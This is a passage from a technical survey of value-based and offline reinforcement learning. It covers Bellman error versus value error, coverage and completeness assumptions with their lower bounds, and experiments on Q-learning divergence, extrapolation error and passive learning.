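where ε₀ is the Bellman error now, ε₁ is the Bellman error after one more step of the policy, and so on. The leftover value error is multiplied by γ at each replacement, so it vanishes in the limit. This is the formula for the return with Bellman errors in place of rewards.

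In the earlier chain from A to B to C, with γ at 0.9, the network wrongly estimated B at 5, and the Bellman errors were 3.6, −4 and 0. The identity gives A a value error of

3.6 + 0.9 × (−4) + 0.81 × 0 = 0

A's estimate is right because A's Bellman error and B's discounted Bellman error cancel. When all three estimates were 1 too high, the Bellman errors were 0.1, 0.1 and 1. After discounting, they add up to 0.1 + 0.09 + 0.81 = 1 at A, which is again A's value error.

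### How far apart the two errors can be

The identity limits how much the two errors can differ. If no Bellman error is larger than M, the sum is at most M(1 + γ + γ² + …), which is M/(1 − γ). In the other direction, a Bellman error can't exceed the state's own value error plus γ times the next one. Together these give

largest Bellman error / (1 + γ) ≤ largest value error ≤ largest Bellman error / (1 − γ)

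Fujimoto and colleagues state the same limits for averages. With γ at 0.99, if the average Bellman error is 1, the average value error can be anywhere from about 0.5 to 100. These limits hold only if the average weights each state by how often the policy visits it in the long run. The paper's average gives later steps less weight, so the upper limit can fail. If the only Bellman error in a long chain occurs 200 steps after the start, the average value error is 201 times the average Bellman error.

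With a discount factor of 0.99, Bellman errors of about 1 can occur when the value estimates are off by 100 or by only about 0.5. If every estimate is 100 too high, each Bellman error is 100 − 99 = 1. If the policy alternates between two states, and the estimate is about 0.5 too high for one and about 0.5 too low for the other, the Bellman errors are also about 1 in size.

Value errors with the same sign mostly cancel in each Bellman error, as in the earlier examples. The small remainders also share a sign, so they add up to a large total over the future. As a result, the less accurate of two value functions can have the smaller Bellman error everywhere. For example, the estimates that are 100 too high have a Bellman error of 1. Estimates that are off by 1.99, up or down at random, are about fifty times more accurate, but their expected Bellman error is 1.99.

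The upper limit is still useful. If the Bellman error over the states the policy visits averages 0.001, the average value error is at most 0.1. But using this limit requires measuring the Bellman error on all of those states.

### One missing transition

Fujimoto and colleagues give a two-state example of what happens when data are missing. The first state leads to the second, and the data contain only that step. All rewards are zero, so both true values are zero. With γ at 0.9, estimates of 90 and 100 have no Bellman error on the data, because 90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0. Estimates of 0 and −100 are right about the first state but have a Bellman error of 90 there. Someone choosing between these pairs by Bellman error on this dataset would pick 90 and 100, even though 90 is wrong for the only state the dataset covers.

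The general proof follows from the identity. Take any state and action that are missing from the data but that the policy can reach from a state in the data. Add an amount k to the reward for this missing pair and compute the true values for the altered reward. These values satisfy the original Bellman equation everywhere except at the missing pair, so their Bellman error on the data is zero. At every other state, they are wrong by

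k × expected discounted number of future visits to the missing pair

Since k can be any number, infinitely many wrong value functions fit the data perfectly. In the chain without the step out of C, setting k to 10 gives the earlier estimates of 16.2, 18 and 20.

Training still ends with one particular value function, which depends on how the network generalizes. With fitted Q-evaluation, if the network's weights put C at 12 instead of 10, B settles at 10.8 and A at 9.72. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that a round of this method reduces the largest error on the data whenever that error is larger than γ times the largest error in the next states' estimates. The network therefore has to generalize well during training as well as afterwards. Bellman residual minimization can also change the estimate at C to agree with a wrong estimate at B, which fits their experimental finding that residual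 minimization was less accurate on off-policy data.

### Coverage

Data can also contain a state-action pair too rarely to be useful. Theorists measure this with concentrability, a number C such that, under any policy and at any step, the probability of a pair is at most C times its share of the data. If some policy reaches a pair 10 percent of the time and the pair makes up 0.1 percent of the data, C is at least 100. If a reachable pair is missing from the data, there is no finite C.

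Good coverage depends on the environment as well as the data. *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Jiang, 2019) shows this with a tree of choices. With two actions and 30 levels, the tree has about a billion endings. For each ending, some policy reaches it with certainty, but in any dataset at least one ending has a share of no more than about a billionth. C is therefore about a billion or more even for the best possible data. By contrast, Chen and Jiang prove that when an agent with four actions sees camera images of a maze with 100 cells, some data distribution has a C of only 400, no matter how many different images there are.

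### Realizability and completeness

The other assumptions concern the function class, the set of value functions the network can represent. The class is realizable if it contains the correct value function, usually Q∗. It is Bellman complete if applying a Bellman update to any function in the class produces another function in the class. According to Rawat, realizability concerns only the final answer, while completeness also concerns the targets used during training.

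The earlier example with estimates of w and 2w is realizable, because w = 0 gives the true values. It is not complete, because no weight can match the Bellman targets for w = 1.

If we shrink this class to the single function with w = 0, it becomes complete, because updating zeros gives zeros. Enlarging a class can therefore break completeness, and *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* points out that adding a single function can be enough. This makes it hard to choose a network. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) contrasts this difficulty with supervised learning, where a developer whose model underfits can use a richer one. Here, a richer class may violate the completeness assumption more.

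A full table is always complete. Chen and Jiang also show that a table that treats groups of states as identical is complete only if, for each action, all states in a group have the same reward and the same probability of moving to each group. Realizability requires much less, only that the states in a group have the same optimal values. Even realizability for every policy does not guarantee completeness. With linear features, neither property implies the other, according to *A Tutorial* (2025).

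If the data have good coverage and the class is complete, offline learning works. Chen and Jiang prove this for fitted Q-iteration, the version of the frozen-copy method that uses the maximum over actions. With high probability, it finds a policy whose return is within a fraction ε of the largest possible value of the best return, provided the number of transitions is about

C × log(number of functions in the class) / [ ε² (1 − γ)⁴ ]

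The number of states does not appear in the upper bound on the data needed. Halving ε multiplies the bound by four, and raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by 10,000. A particular problem may need far less data than the bound.

Chen and Jiang conjectured that coverage and realizability are not enough without completeness, but could not prove it. They found that a proof would have to deal with learners that use a model of the environment, because a learner with a list of candidate models that includes the true one can construct suitable function classes from them and needs no further completeness assumption. They therefore limited their formal conjecture to learners that can access each state only through the values that the candidate functions assign to it.

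### Errors that double at every level

In *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) assume that a linear function of the features can represent every policy's values exactly, and that the data cover all d features as evenly as possible. These conditions would make accurate prediction easy in ordinary regression. For a task with H steps, however, the paper proves that any algorithm may need a number of samples proportional to (d/2)ᴴ just to estimate the value of one policy.

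The hard environment has a level for each step. With d = 8, each level has four ordinary states and one special state. One action leads from any state to the special state on the next level. The other leads from an ordinary state to its counterpart on the next level. The data contain only ordinary states.

The special state's features are half the sum of the four ordinary states' features for the first action, so its value must be half the sum of their values. If each ordinary state has value x, the special state has value 2x. An ordinary state one level earlier that leads to this special state without a reward also has value 2x, so the special state on that earlier level has value 4x. The special states give rewards that make this doubling exact, but the data don't include those rewards.

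After 20 levels, the value has grown by a factor of about a million. Each ordinary state on the last level gives a reward of +1 or −1. The special state at the start is worth 0 if these rewards average zero, and 1 if they average one millionth. Distinguishing the two cases takes roughly 4²⁰ samples, or about a trillion. The features extend correctly to the missing states, but they amplify any error in the estimates.

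Completeness would prevent this, as would data close enough to what the policy encounters. For the standard least-squares method, Wang and colleagues bound the squared error by a product that includes one factor for each level. The factor is 1 when the recorded features match those the policy encounters next, and it grows with the mismatch. Over twenty levels, factors of 1.1 multiply to 6.7 and factors of 4 multiply to about a trillion.

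This result did not settle the conjecture, because the missing special states are reachable, which makes C infinite. The environment with random rewards also has deterministic transitions. In such environments, good coverage and realizability are enough, because Bellman residual minimization does not have the double-sampling problem.

### A hard case with good coverage

Dylan Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, proved that coverage and realizability are not enough. (Dean Foster, who worked on the linear result, is a different person.) In their example, the agent's only real choice is at the start. Action 1 leads to a state that gives a known reward of about 3/8 on every step. Action 2 leads to a random member of a hidden group of "planted" states. From there, the agent moves either to X, which gives a reward of 1 on every step, or to Y, which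 gives no reward.

Many unplanted states look just like the planted ones, but no policy can reach them. They lead to Y or to another state, Z. The data contain planted and unplanted states in equal proportion to their numbers, with nothing to tell them apart. They include steps into Z but none out of it, so its reward remains unknown. The true environment belongs to one of two families:

| | Family 1 | Family 2 |
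|---|---|---|
| Share of these states that are planted | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance that a planted state leads to X | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance that an unplanted state leads to Z | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Recorded steps that lead to X | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Recorded steps that lead to Z | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Recorded steps that lead to Y | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Better action at the start | 1 | 2 |

Both families produce the same overall frequencies in the data, although their best actions differ. Evidence that distinguishes the families comes mainly from seeing the same state more than once. For example, the probability that a planted state leads to X on two separate occasions is 1/16 in family 1 and 1/4 in family 2. States rarely repeat when there are very many of them.

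Foster and colleagues prove that the number of transitions any algorithm needs is at least a constant times the cube root of the number of states. With fewer, its policy falls short of the best return by a fixed fraction of the maximum in some of these environments. The constant is small, so with a billion states their proof covers only datasets of up to 50 transitions. But the number of states can be arbitrarily large, while C never exceeds 16 and the class contains only two value functions. So no guarantee that depends only on C, the size of the class, the discount factor and the desired accuracy can hold in general.

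Z's reward is 1/3 in family 1 and 1 in family 2, which makes planted and unplanted states equally valuable within each family, so two value functions are enough for realizability for every policy. Completeness fails because the updates mix the families. If we update family 1's values using transitions from family 2, the targets for planted and unplanted states are in the ratio 1/2 to 1/6. A complete class would need a separate function for every possible planted group, and the number of these groups grows exponentially with the number of states.

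The unreachable states make the data in this example misleading. Without them, every intermediate state would be planted, and a learner could directly estimate the chance of reaching X. An agent that could act would also avoid the problem, because it could try action 2 repeatedly and average the returns. The number of attempts it needed would not depend on the number of states.

Foster and colleagues also prove a version in which the data come from policies acting in the environment, since a dataset that contains unreachable states may seem unfair. They stack many layers of planted and unplanted states, so that Z is reachable but only with a tiny probability. The required amount of data still grows either with a power of the number of states, up to logarithmic factors, or exponentially with C or 1/(1 − γ). Both environments are constructed worst cases, so the results rule out a general guarantee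 but don't show how often offline learning fails in practice.

### Covering one good policy

All-policy coverage is a demanding condition for hospital records, because they would have to cover even treatment policies that no competent doctor would follow. A weaker condition, single-policy coverage, requires the data to cover only one good policy. Rawat describes it as central to pessimistic methods, which assign lower values to actions that the data support poorly. But these methods usually need completeness for the Bellman update of every candidate policy, because they evaluate many policies while choosing one.

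Zhan, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability*, replace completeness with a different requirement. Their method learns a value function v together with a density ratio w(s, a), which is how often the learned policy visits a state and action divided by how often the data contain them. Both enter an objective of the form

(1 − γ) × average v at the start + average of w(s, a) [ r + γ v(s′) − v(s) ] − penalty

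The expression in square brackets is the temporal-difference error. The method looks for the w that maximizes this objective when v is chosen to minimize it. At the solution, w describes visits that are possible in the environment. The final policy takes the actions in the data with probabilities adjusted by w. Because the objective does not square the temporal-difference error, randomness in the next state averages out.

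The penalty grows as w departs from the data. In one example, going left from the starting state guarantees a reward of 1. Going right leads to a state where one of two actions gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, but the data contain neither action. The optimal value is 1 on both sides, so without the penalty the method may go right and then have to choose between the two actions with no data on either. The penalty makes it go left, where the data show which action to take.

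Zhan and colleagues prove that the method finds a nearly optimal policy if the function classes contain the right v and w for the penalized problem and the data cover a suitable policy. Their simplest version requires the data to cover both the penalized and the unpenalized optimal policy. A later version limits w in advance and does not assume that the data cover an optimal policy, though it does assume that they came from a real policy acting in the environment. It guarantees a return close to that of the best policy within the chosen limit, so the guarantee is weak if the data cover only poor policies.

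The method needs more data than the all-policy guarantee suggests. In the simplest version with a quadratic penalty, the bound on the amount of data grows with 1/ε⁶, where ε is the permitted shortfall, so halving ε multiplies the bound by 64 instead of four. Using the method also requires knowing how the original policy chose its actions or estimating this from the records.

The result does not contradict the lower bound. In the example with planted states, the right w is zero for every unplanted state, so a class that always contains it needs a function for each possible group of planted states. The required amount of data depends on the logarithm of the class's size, which then grows with the number of states. Choosing a small class that contains the right w requires prior knowledge of which states a good policy visits.

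### Results from 2025 and 2026

*On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) proves that realizability of Q∗, completeness and coverage of one good policy are not enough for general function classes, although a 2024 result had shown that they are enough for linear classes. The table below compares these results with the earlier ones. "Yes" means that the required data need not grow with the number of states or exponentially with the number of steps.

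| What the data cover | What the function class contains | General guarantee? |
|---|---|---|
| Every policy | Q∗ and all Bellman targets | Yes |
| Every policy | The values of every policy | No |
| Every linear feature | The values of every policy | No |
| One good policy | Q∗ and all Bellman targets, linear class | Yes |
| One good policy | Q∗ and all Bellman targets, general class | No |
| One good policy | The right v and w for the penalized problem | Yes |

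Another line of work tries to avoid the need for completeness by reweighting transitions. *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* (2025) does this for fitted Q-evaluation, with weights based on occupancy, which is how often a policy visits each state and action. The on-policy convergence proof suggests why this could help, since it relies on weighting states by the policy's own visits and does not require completeness. However, weighting can't supply transitions missing from the data, and the method also needs a way to obtain the weights.

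The 2026 paper also characterizes when offline learning is possible without completeness in environments of low Bellman rank. This is the rank of a table with a row for each policy and a column for each candidate value function, where each entry is the function's average Bellman error over the states that the policy visits. When the rank is low, the Bellman errors under a few policies determine those under all the others. An agent that can explore may collect data under those few policies itself. With a fixed dataset, the paper finds that low rank is not enough and that the data must meet further conditions on how they sample and cover policies.

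## Experiments on stability and on what Bellman error measures

The proofs show that deep Q-learning can diverge, but not how often it does. In 2018, van Hasselt and colleagues measured this on 57 Atari games. They trained versions of DQN with 336 combinations of settings, three times on each game, for a total of more than 57,000 runs. Every reward was between −1 and 1 and γ was 0.99, so no true value could exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 in magnitude. They tracked the estimate with the largest magnitude in each run and called it "soft divergence" when that magnitude exceeded 100.

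Plain Q-learning soft-diverged in 61 percent of runs, and its estimates often exceeded a million. But no run diverged without bound, and many inflated estimates later fell back below 100. The two-state example had behaved the same way once it was given an extra trainable weight.

### What inflated the estimates

The experiment compared four training targets that differ in which network picks the next action and which network supplies that action's value. The frozen copy of the network changed only every 10,000 frames.

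| Target | Picks the next action | Supplies its value | Runs with soft divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Current network | Current network | 61% |
| Inverse double Q-learning | Frozen copy | Current network | 33% |
| Target Q-learning | Frozen copy | Frozen copy | Below 33% |
| Double Q-learning | Current network | Frozen copy | About 10% |

Inverse double Q-learning reduces overestimation, which alone nearly halved the rate, but its target still moves with every update. Double Q-learning also freezes the value used in the target, which lowered the rate much further.

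Bootstrapping later also had a large effect. With plain Q-learning, 94 percent of runs with one-step targets soft-diverged, compared with 21 percent of runs with ten-step targets, which depend less on the network's own estimates.

DQN trains on random batches from a replay buffer, a store of the agent's past transitions. Prioritized replay draws transitions with large temporal-difference errors more often. At the strongest setting, a transition with ten times the error was a hundred times as likely to be drawn, which moves the training data further from what any policy would visit. As prioritization became stronger, the share of runs that soft-diverged rose from 52 to 77 percent for plain Q-learning and from 2 to 23 percent for double Q-learning. Importance sampling partly corrects for the uneven draws, and runs without it soft-diverged somewhat more often.

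With plain Q-learning, 67 percent of runs with larger networks soft-diverged, compared with 53 percent of runs with small ones. With double Q-learning, network size made little difference. The researchers had expected larger networks to be more stable, because a network with enough capacity might store each value separately, like a table.

Measurements by Achiam and colleagues a year later suggest why. Using untrained networks and data from simulated robots, they calculated how much updating one estimate would change the others. In wider networks, an update changed its own estimate more, but the spillover to other estimates, relative to that direct effect, did not clearly fall. Deeper networks had more relative spillover. If the same is true of the Atari networks, which differed only in width, enlarging them made each update bigger without making the network any more like a table, where an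 update changes only one entry.

### Inflated estimates and game scores

Runs with impossible estimates usually scored worse, but Q-learning sometimes played reasonably well with estimates around 1,000. The researchers think these estimates were too high but still roughly in the right order. An agent that picks the action with the highest Q-value makes the same choices if every estimate is ten times too high.

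The best-scoring combination used plain Q-learning, the least stable of the four targets, with ten-step returns, a large network and uniform replay. This makes it hard to tell how much the inflation itself harms play. Ten-step returns also pass reward information back to earlier states faster, so they could raise scores and reduce inflation as two separate effects.

The experiment varied the settings systematically, so it is good evidence that they change the rate of inflation on Atari. It is weaker evidence about accuracy, because realistic values in these games are far below 100 and an estimate of 90 could be badly wrong without counting as soft divergence. Each run also lasted only about 20 million frames, which was enough to study early learning but too short to reach the best scores of the time, so the experiment would have missed agents whose estimates inflated later in training.

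### Bellman error on simulated robots

The Atari experiment could detect only impossible values, because the true values were unknown. In 2022, Fujimoto and colleagues measured value errors directly in five simulated robots. For each robot, they trained an expert policy, froze it, and tested how well different methods could learn its values from a dataset of a million transitions. To find a true value, they reset the simulator to a given state and action, ran the expert for 1,000 steps and added up the discounted rewards.

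They made the datasets progressively less like the expert's behaviour. At noise level 0.2, for instance, the policy that collected the data chose a random action 20 percent of the time. Otherwise it took the expert's action and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, on a scale where actions run from −1 to 1. As a result, hardly any recorded action was exactly the one the expert would have chosen.

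These results are for HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, and were measured on separate test data with the same noise level. Bellman errors are squared and averaged, and value error is given as a fraction of the expert's average true value.

| Noise in the data | Residual minimization: Bellman error | Residual minimization: value error | Fitted Q-evaluation: Bellman error | Fitted Q-evaluation: value error |
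|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 0.03 | 38.96 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 2.02 | 0.36 | 1375.71 | 0.13 |
| 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.47 | 2441.75 | 0.12 |
| 0.3 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 1219.08 | 0.18 |
| 0.4 | 0.18 | 0.48 | 244.47 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 144.04 | 0.25 |

At noise 0.5, residual minimization had a Bellman error 1,600 times smaller than fitted Q-evaluation, but its value error was twice as large. Fitted Q-evaluation had the lower value error on all 25 noisy datasets across the five robots. As noise increased from 0.1, residual minimization's Bellman error on HalfCheetah fell steadily while its value estimates became less accurate.

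HalfCheetah's average true value is 1,382, so a value error of 0.50 is about 690 in units of reward. The root-mean-square Bellman error on the recorded pairs is √0.09 = 0.3. By the error identity, the value error is the discounted sum of the Bellman errors along the expert's future path. Only the first term of that sum comes from a recorded pair, so the later terms must supply nearly all of the 690. Their discount factors add up to 99, so the Bellman errors later in the expert's path must average at least 7 in size, more than twenty times the error on the recorded pairs.

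### Rankings with complete data

Missing data do not explain everything. Fujimoto and colleagues also trained on a single 1,000-step run by the expert, which included every relevant transition. They could add Monte Carlo on this dataset, whereas on the others it would have learned the noisy policy's values. The errors below are average absolute errors in units of reward.

| Method | HalfCheetah: Bellman error | HalfCheetah: value error | Ant: Bellman error | Ant: value error |
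|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual minimization | 0.41 | 23.39 | 0.42 | 16.02 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | 0.76 | 8.89 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Monte Carlo | 2.76 | 2.75 | 0.14 | 0.15 |

Ranking the methods by Bellman error gives the exact reverse of the correct order on HalfCheetah but the correct order on Ant, a four-legged robot. Residual minimization had the largest value error on all five robots. Its estimates tended to be wrong in the same direction for long stretches of the run, so neighbouring errors cancelled in the Bellman error.

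Slow learning might also have been the cause, since residual minimization corrects shared errors slowly. But in a related test on a million of the expert's transitions, training ten times as long did not change the ranking of the methods.

Bellman error is more informative when all the candidates come from the same method. Fujimoto and colleagues took 60 value functions trained by residual minimization on the various datasets and measured their Bellman error and value error on the expert's data. The correlation between the two was between 0.74 and 0.99, depending on the robot. But on data with noise 0.1, it was between −0.46 and −0.83, so functions with lower Bellman error tended to be less accurate. Someone with only off-policy data could therefore do worse by picking the candidate with the smallest Bellman error than by picking at random.

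### Generalization during training

The noisy data almost never include the expert's next action, so both methods rely on an estimate of that action's value. Residual minimization can change the estimate to make the equation hold, whereas fitted Q-evaluation keeps the value the network generalized from similar actions. According to Fujimoto and colleagues, this is why the two methods differ in accuracy.

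In another test that supports this account, they used residual minimization to evaluate a much weaker policy, taken from early in the expert's training. On the noisiest datasets, it produced the same average value as it had for the expert. The estimates barely depended on the policy being evaluated, and were usually closer to zero and to the value of the policy that had collected the data.

Fitted Q-evaluation therefore depends on good generalization from the start of training, when the network has hardly learned which features of a state matter. The researchers expect this to make the method sensitive to small changes in its settings. On HalfCheetah at noise 0.1 and 0.2, several of the repeated runs diverged. The researchers left those runs out of the averages, so the table makes fitted Q-evaluation look more dependable than it was, though this does not weaken their case against Bellman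 error.

Keeping the policy fixed isolated the accuracy of the values, but it also excluded the overestimation that comes from choosing the action with the highest estimate. An average value error also doesn't show whether a network ranks actions correctly. Because the simulators were deterministic, residual minimization avoided the double-sampling problem, and its results would probably be worse in a random environment.

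Sutton described the temporal-difference error both as the difference between successive predictions and as the difference between a target and a prediction. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors* (Rojas and Lee, 2026) shows that the two are not always the same in deep reinforcement learning, which raises the question of what networks are minimizing.

### Stability without a target network

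A target network stabilizes training but also delays it, because new information reaches the targets only when the target network is updated. Achiam and colleagues instead tried to stop a change to one estimate from altering others. For each batch, their method solves a system of equations to find an update that moves every estimate towards its own target with little interference between them. Without a target network, it performed about as well as two leading algorithms on simulated robots. With ReLU networks, the most common kind, it still diverged occasionally unless the researchers lowered the learning rate, which hurt performance. The method does not correct for side effects on states and actions outside the batch.

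*Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (Gallici, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) uses layer normalization, which rescales a hidden layer's outputs separately for each input. In the paper's analysis, the rescaled features of any state form a vector φ of length at most 1, whatever the weights of the earlier layers. The value is V(s) = w·φ, where w is the last layer's weight vector.

A simplified case shows why this helps. If all rewards are zero, a small TD update changes the squared length of w in proportion to

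V(s) [ γV(s′) − V(s) ]

For a given V(s′), this is at most γ²V(s′)²/4, reached when V(s) is half of γV(s′). Because the features have length at most 1, V(s′) cannot be larger than the length of w. The growth is therefore at most γ²/4 times the squared length of w, and this factor is about 0.245 when γ is 0.99. In the two-state example the factor was 0.98, because the second state's feature was 2. Weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero at every update, prevents the growth if its strength is above 0.245. This limit holds for any data distribution, including those in off-policy learning.

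Gallici and colleagues prove that TD learning with both ingredients converges if the hidden layer is wide enough, the weights stay within fixed bounds and the step sizes shrink appropriately. The layer must be wide because a network's curvature can also cause divergence, and this effect fades as width increases.

Convergence does not make the values right, as they point out, and strong weight decay can make them very wrong. Suppose a state always leads back to itself with a reward of 1, its feature has a length of 1, and γ is 0.99. The true value is 100. With a decay of 0.245, training stops where

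1 − 0.01V = 0.245V

which gives V ≈ 3.9. The researchers advise using weight decay sparingly. On Baird's counterexample, layer normalization did most of the work and a small amount of decay did the rest. In all their other tests layer normalization was enough on its own, so their main experiments rely on a version that the theorem does not cover.

Those experiments used PQN, a form of Q-learning without a target network or a large replay buffer. It plays many copies of a game at once and learns from the fresh data. With 100 million extra frames of training, it matched the median Atari score of Rainbow, an elaborate descendant of DQN, in about a fiftieth of the time. It reached human-level scores in 40 of the 57 games.

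On a set of ten games, removing layer normalization made the scores significantly worse. One-step targets were also clearly worse than targets that blend in longer returns, which agrees with the 2018 results. Adding a large replay buffer did not change the final performance but made training about six times slower. PQN collects data with its current policy plus some random exploration, so the data stay close to on-policy, and the experiments provide little evidence about stability on data from a very different policy. A good score also does not show that the values are accurate.

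### Follow-ups in 2025 and 2026

Another algorithm, CrossQ, removed the target network by using batch normalization, which rescales features using statistics from a whole batch. *Scaling CrossQ with Weight Normalization* (2025) found that CrossQ's weights grow much larger than those of SAC, a standard algorithm for robot control that keeps its target networks. In a normalized network, doubling the weights leaves the output unchanged but halves the gradient, so each update changes the weights by only a quarter as much relative to their size. Learning therefore slows as the weights grow.

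The weights grow faster when the agent makes more updates for each new transition, which developers do to learn more from limited data. *Scaling Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Batch and Weight Normalization* (2025) counters this by controlling the size of the weights directly. Its version of CrossQ also brings back the target network that CrossQ had dropped, so normalization has not made target networks obsolete even in this line of work. *Pseudo-Quantized Actor-Critic Algorithm for Robustness to Noisy Temporal Difference Error* (2026) describes a 2025 compromise by Vincent and colleagues, which saves memory by sharing every layer except the last between the main network and the target network.

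How long to freeze the copy is still a matter of trial and error. In experiments from *The Role of Target Update Frequencies in Q-Learning* (2026), training sometimes failed entirely with short periods, improved quickly but then stalled with medium ones, and succeeded slowly with long ones. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), DQN and its relatives have learned stably in some games, but the fundamental causes of instability remain.

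*Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* (2026) proves that Q-learning with linear features and a constant step size converges if the frozen period is long enough and the features and data meet certain conditions. The two-state example cannot meet these conditions when both states count equally, because it then diverges however long the copy stays frozen.

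## Experiments on learning from fixed data

The 2022 experiments on simulated robots kept the policy fixed, so an inflated value estimate could not change what the robot did. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent uses its estimates to choose actions, and some of the available actions are missing from the dataset. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2019) calls the unrealistic values that a network can assign to such actions "extrapolation error".

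### From a missing action to a wrong value

An example adapted from their paper has two states. Going forward from state 1 earns a reward of 1 and leads to state 2. From state 2, going back leads to state 1 and going forward leaves the agent in state 2, and neither action earns a reward. The best policy alternates between the states, and the dataset contains only that policy's two transitions. With γ at 0.9, going forward from state 1 is worth 5.26 and going back from state 2 is worth 4.74.

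Suppose a Q-learning network starts with both of these values right. An error can then spread as follows:

1. The target for going forward from state 1 is 1 plus 0.9 times the highest estimate in state 2. Computing it requires a value for going forward in state 2, which the data lack.
2. The only data on going forward come from state 1, so the network gives the action the same value in state 2, which is 5.26. Its true value there is 4.26.
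3. The maximum picks this 5.26 over the correct 4.74 for going back.
4. The target for going forward from state 1 becomes 1 + 0.9 × 5.26 = 5.74, so the estimate for a recorded transition is now too high as well.

Raising that estimate also raises the value of the missing action, which raises the target again. The estimates settle at 10 for going forward and 9 for going back, and satisfy the Bellman equation exactly on both recorded transitions. But the agent now goes forward in both states, so it gets stuck in state 2 and never earns another reward. If the network always valued the missing action 20 percent above going forward in state 1, each round would multiply the estimate by 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 and add 1, so the values would grow without limit.

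In the paper's version, an older method takes the maximum only over recorded actions. Its estimates for the recorded transitions stay correct, but the agent still goes forward in both states because 5.26 is higher than 4.74. So leaving unrecorded actions out of the training targets does not stop the agent from choosing them later.

Taking the maximum favours overestimates, so the network's guesses can cause trouble even if they aren't too high on average. Fujimoto and colleagues also point out that errors can arise for actions that are in the data. A few recorded outcomes may misrepresent the true probabilities, and training gives little weight to actions that appear rarely.

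An agent that could act would soon correct the error in the example. Its inflated estimate would make it go forward in state 2, where it would get no reward and stay put. The target for going forward would then be 0.9 times the current estimate for that action. If the network can tell the two states apart, the estimate will keep falling until going back looks better. An online agent therefore tends to collect the data that correct its overestimates. When an estimate is too low, the agent avoids the action and finds out its real value only by exploring. An offline agent cannot make either correction because it cannot collect new data.

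### Three datasets for a hopping robot

To see how much damage this does, Fujimoto and colleagues trained agents on fixed data from Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They used DDPG, a method related to Q-learning that handles continuous actions, such as how hard to drive each joint. DDPG cannot compare infinitely many actions, so it trains a second network to output the action with the highest estimated value.

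For each dataset, one DDPG agent collected a million transitions and another learned from them without acting. The three datasets differed in how the first agent behaved:

| Dataset | How the first agent collected it | Result for the second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Final buffer | Over its whole training, with large random changes to its actions | Worse than the first agent, with very unstable values |
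| Concurrent | Over its whole training, with small random changes, while the second agent trained alongside it | Much worse in every trial, with diverging values |
| Imitation | After training, as an expert | Failed to learn, with rapidly diverging values |

The concurrent result is the most surprising, because both agents ran the same algorithm on the same data. They started with different random weights, and only one of them acted. The acting agent's value estimates remained stable, while the other agent's diverged.

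A network trained to copy the expert's actions did well, so the imitation data contained enough information to control the robot. DDPG, however, soon learned to choose actions that the expert had not taken. On two much simpler tasks, swinging up a pendulum and reaching with a two-jointed arm, DDPG learned successfully from just 5,000 steps of random actions, which could cover most of what mattered in those tasks.

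### Two agents, one stream of data

In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) developed the concurrent test into a series of experiments. They took the idea from a 1963 psychology experiment in which Richard Held and Alan Hein coupled two young animals so that both saw the same things but only one controlled their movements. Only the animal in control developed adequate vision.

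In these experiments, an "active" agent plays a game and learns from it as usual. A "passive" agent starts from different random weights and trains on the same batches in the same order, but plays only when the researchers test it. Both use double Q-learning with a target network. The passive agent performs poorly, which the researchers call the tandem effect. They found it across 57 Atari games, in smaller control tasks and games, and with R2D2, a more elaborate agent. They ran most of the detailed tests on Breakout, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders.

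After 100 million steps, the two networks ranked different actions highest in more than 75 percent of the states in the training data, on average over the 57 games. Their values were similar for the actions that the active agent preferred, but less similar for the others. Some of these differences don't matter, since different actions can have the same effect. In about 12 of the games, the passive network also strongly overestimated some values, and the overestimation grew as training continued.

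### Training without the passive agent's own targets

Ostrovski and colleagues tested whether bootstrapping from bad estimates causes the tandem effect by computing the passive network's targets with the active agent's networks. In one version, the active agent supplied both the choice of next action and its value, so the two networks trained on identical inputs and targets. The active agent learned to play from those targets, but the passive agent still failed to learn effectively in all but the easiest games, such as Pong, and the gap between them shrank only slightly.

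Using the active agent's values almost completely fixed the overestimation. The passive agent could therefore play badly even when its values were not generally inflated.

Another set of experiments began with an agent that could already play. The researchers copied it, froze the original, and trained the copy on new episodes played by the original, so the data came from the copy's own initial policy. In all but the easiest games, the copy quickly lost its skill. It declined more slowly when it trained on a fixed buffer of the original's last million transitions, which came from many slightly different versions of the original.

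Q-learning's maximum might have caused this by favouring overestimates, so the researchers switched to Sarsa, which evaluates the policy that produced the data. The copy's play still collapsed. They then removed bootstrapping and trained the copy by regression on the observed returns. Its error on those returns fell, but its play collapsed again. A network that started this regression from random weights also reached a low error but never played better than random.

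A low average error doesn't show that a network is accurate on actions that rarely appear in the data. Suppose a game has 18 actions, and the original picks its favourite 99 percent of the time and picks at random the other 1 percent. Each of the other 17 actions then makes up only about one in 1,800 training examples, so the network can be far off on all of them and still have a small average error. If the favourite is worth 10 and the network estimates one of the others at 11, the copy will take that other action. It may then reach states that the original never visited, where its estimates could be even worse.

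### What narrowed the gap

Ostrovski and colleagues varied the data, the training and the network to see what would help the passive agent.

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| The active agent took more random actions | The passive agent came much closer to it |
| The game sometimes repeated the previous action instead of obeying | No substantial effect |
| The passive agent learned from a larger buffer | It still fell well behind, but mostly later |
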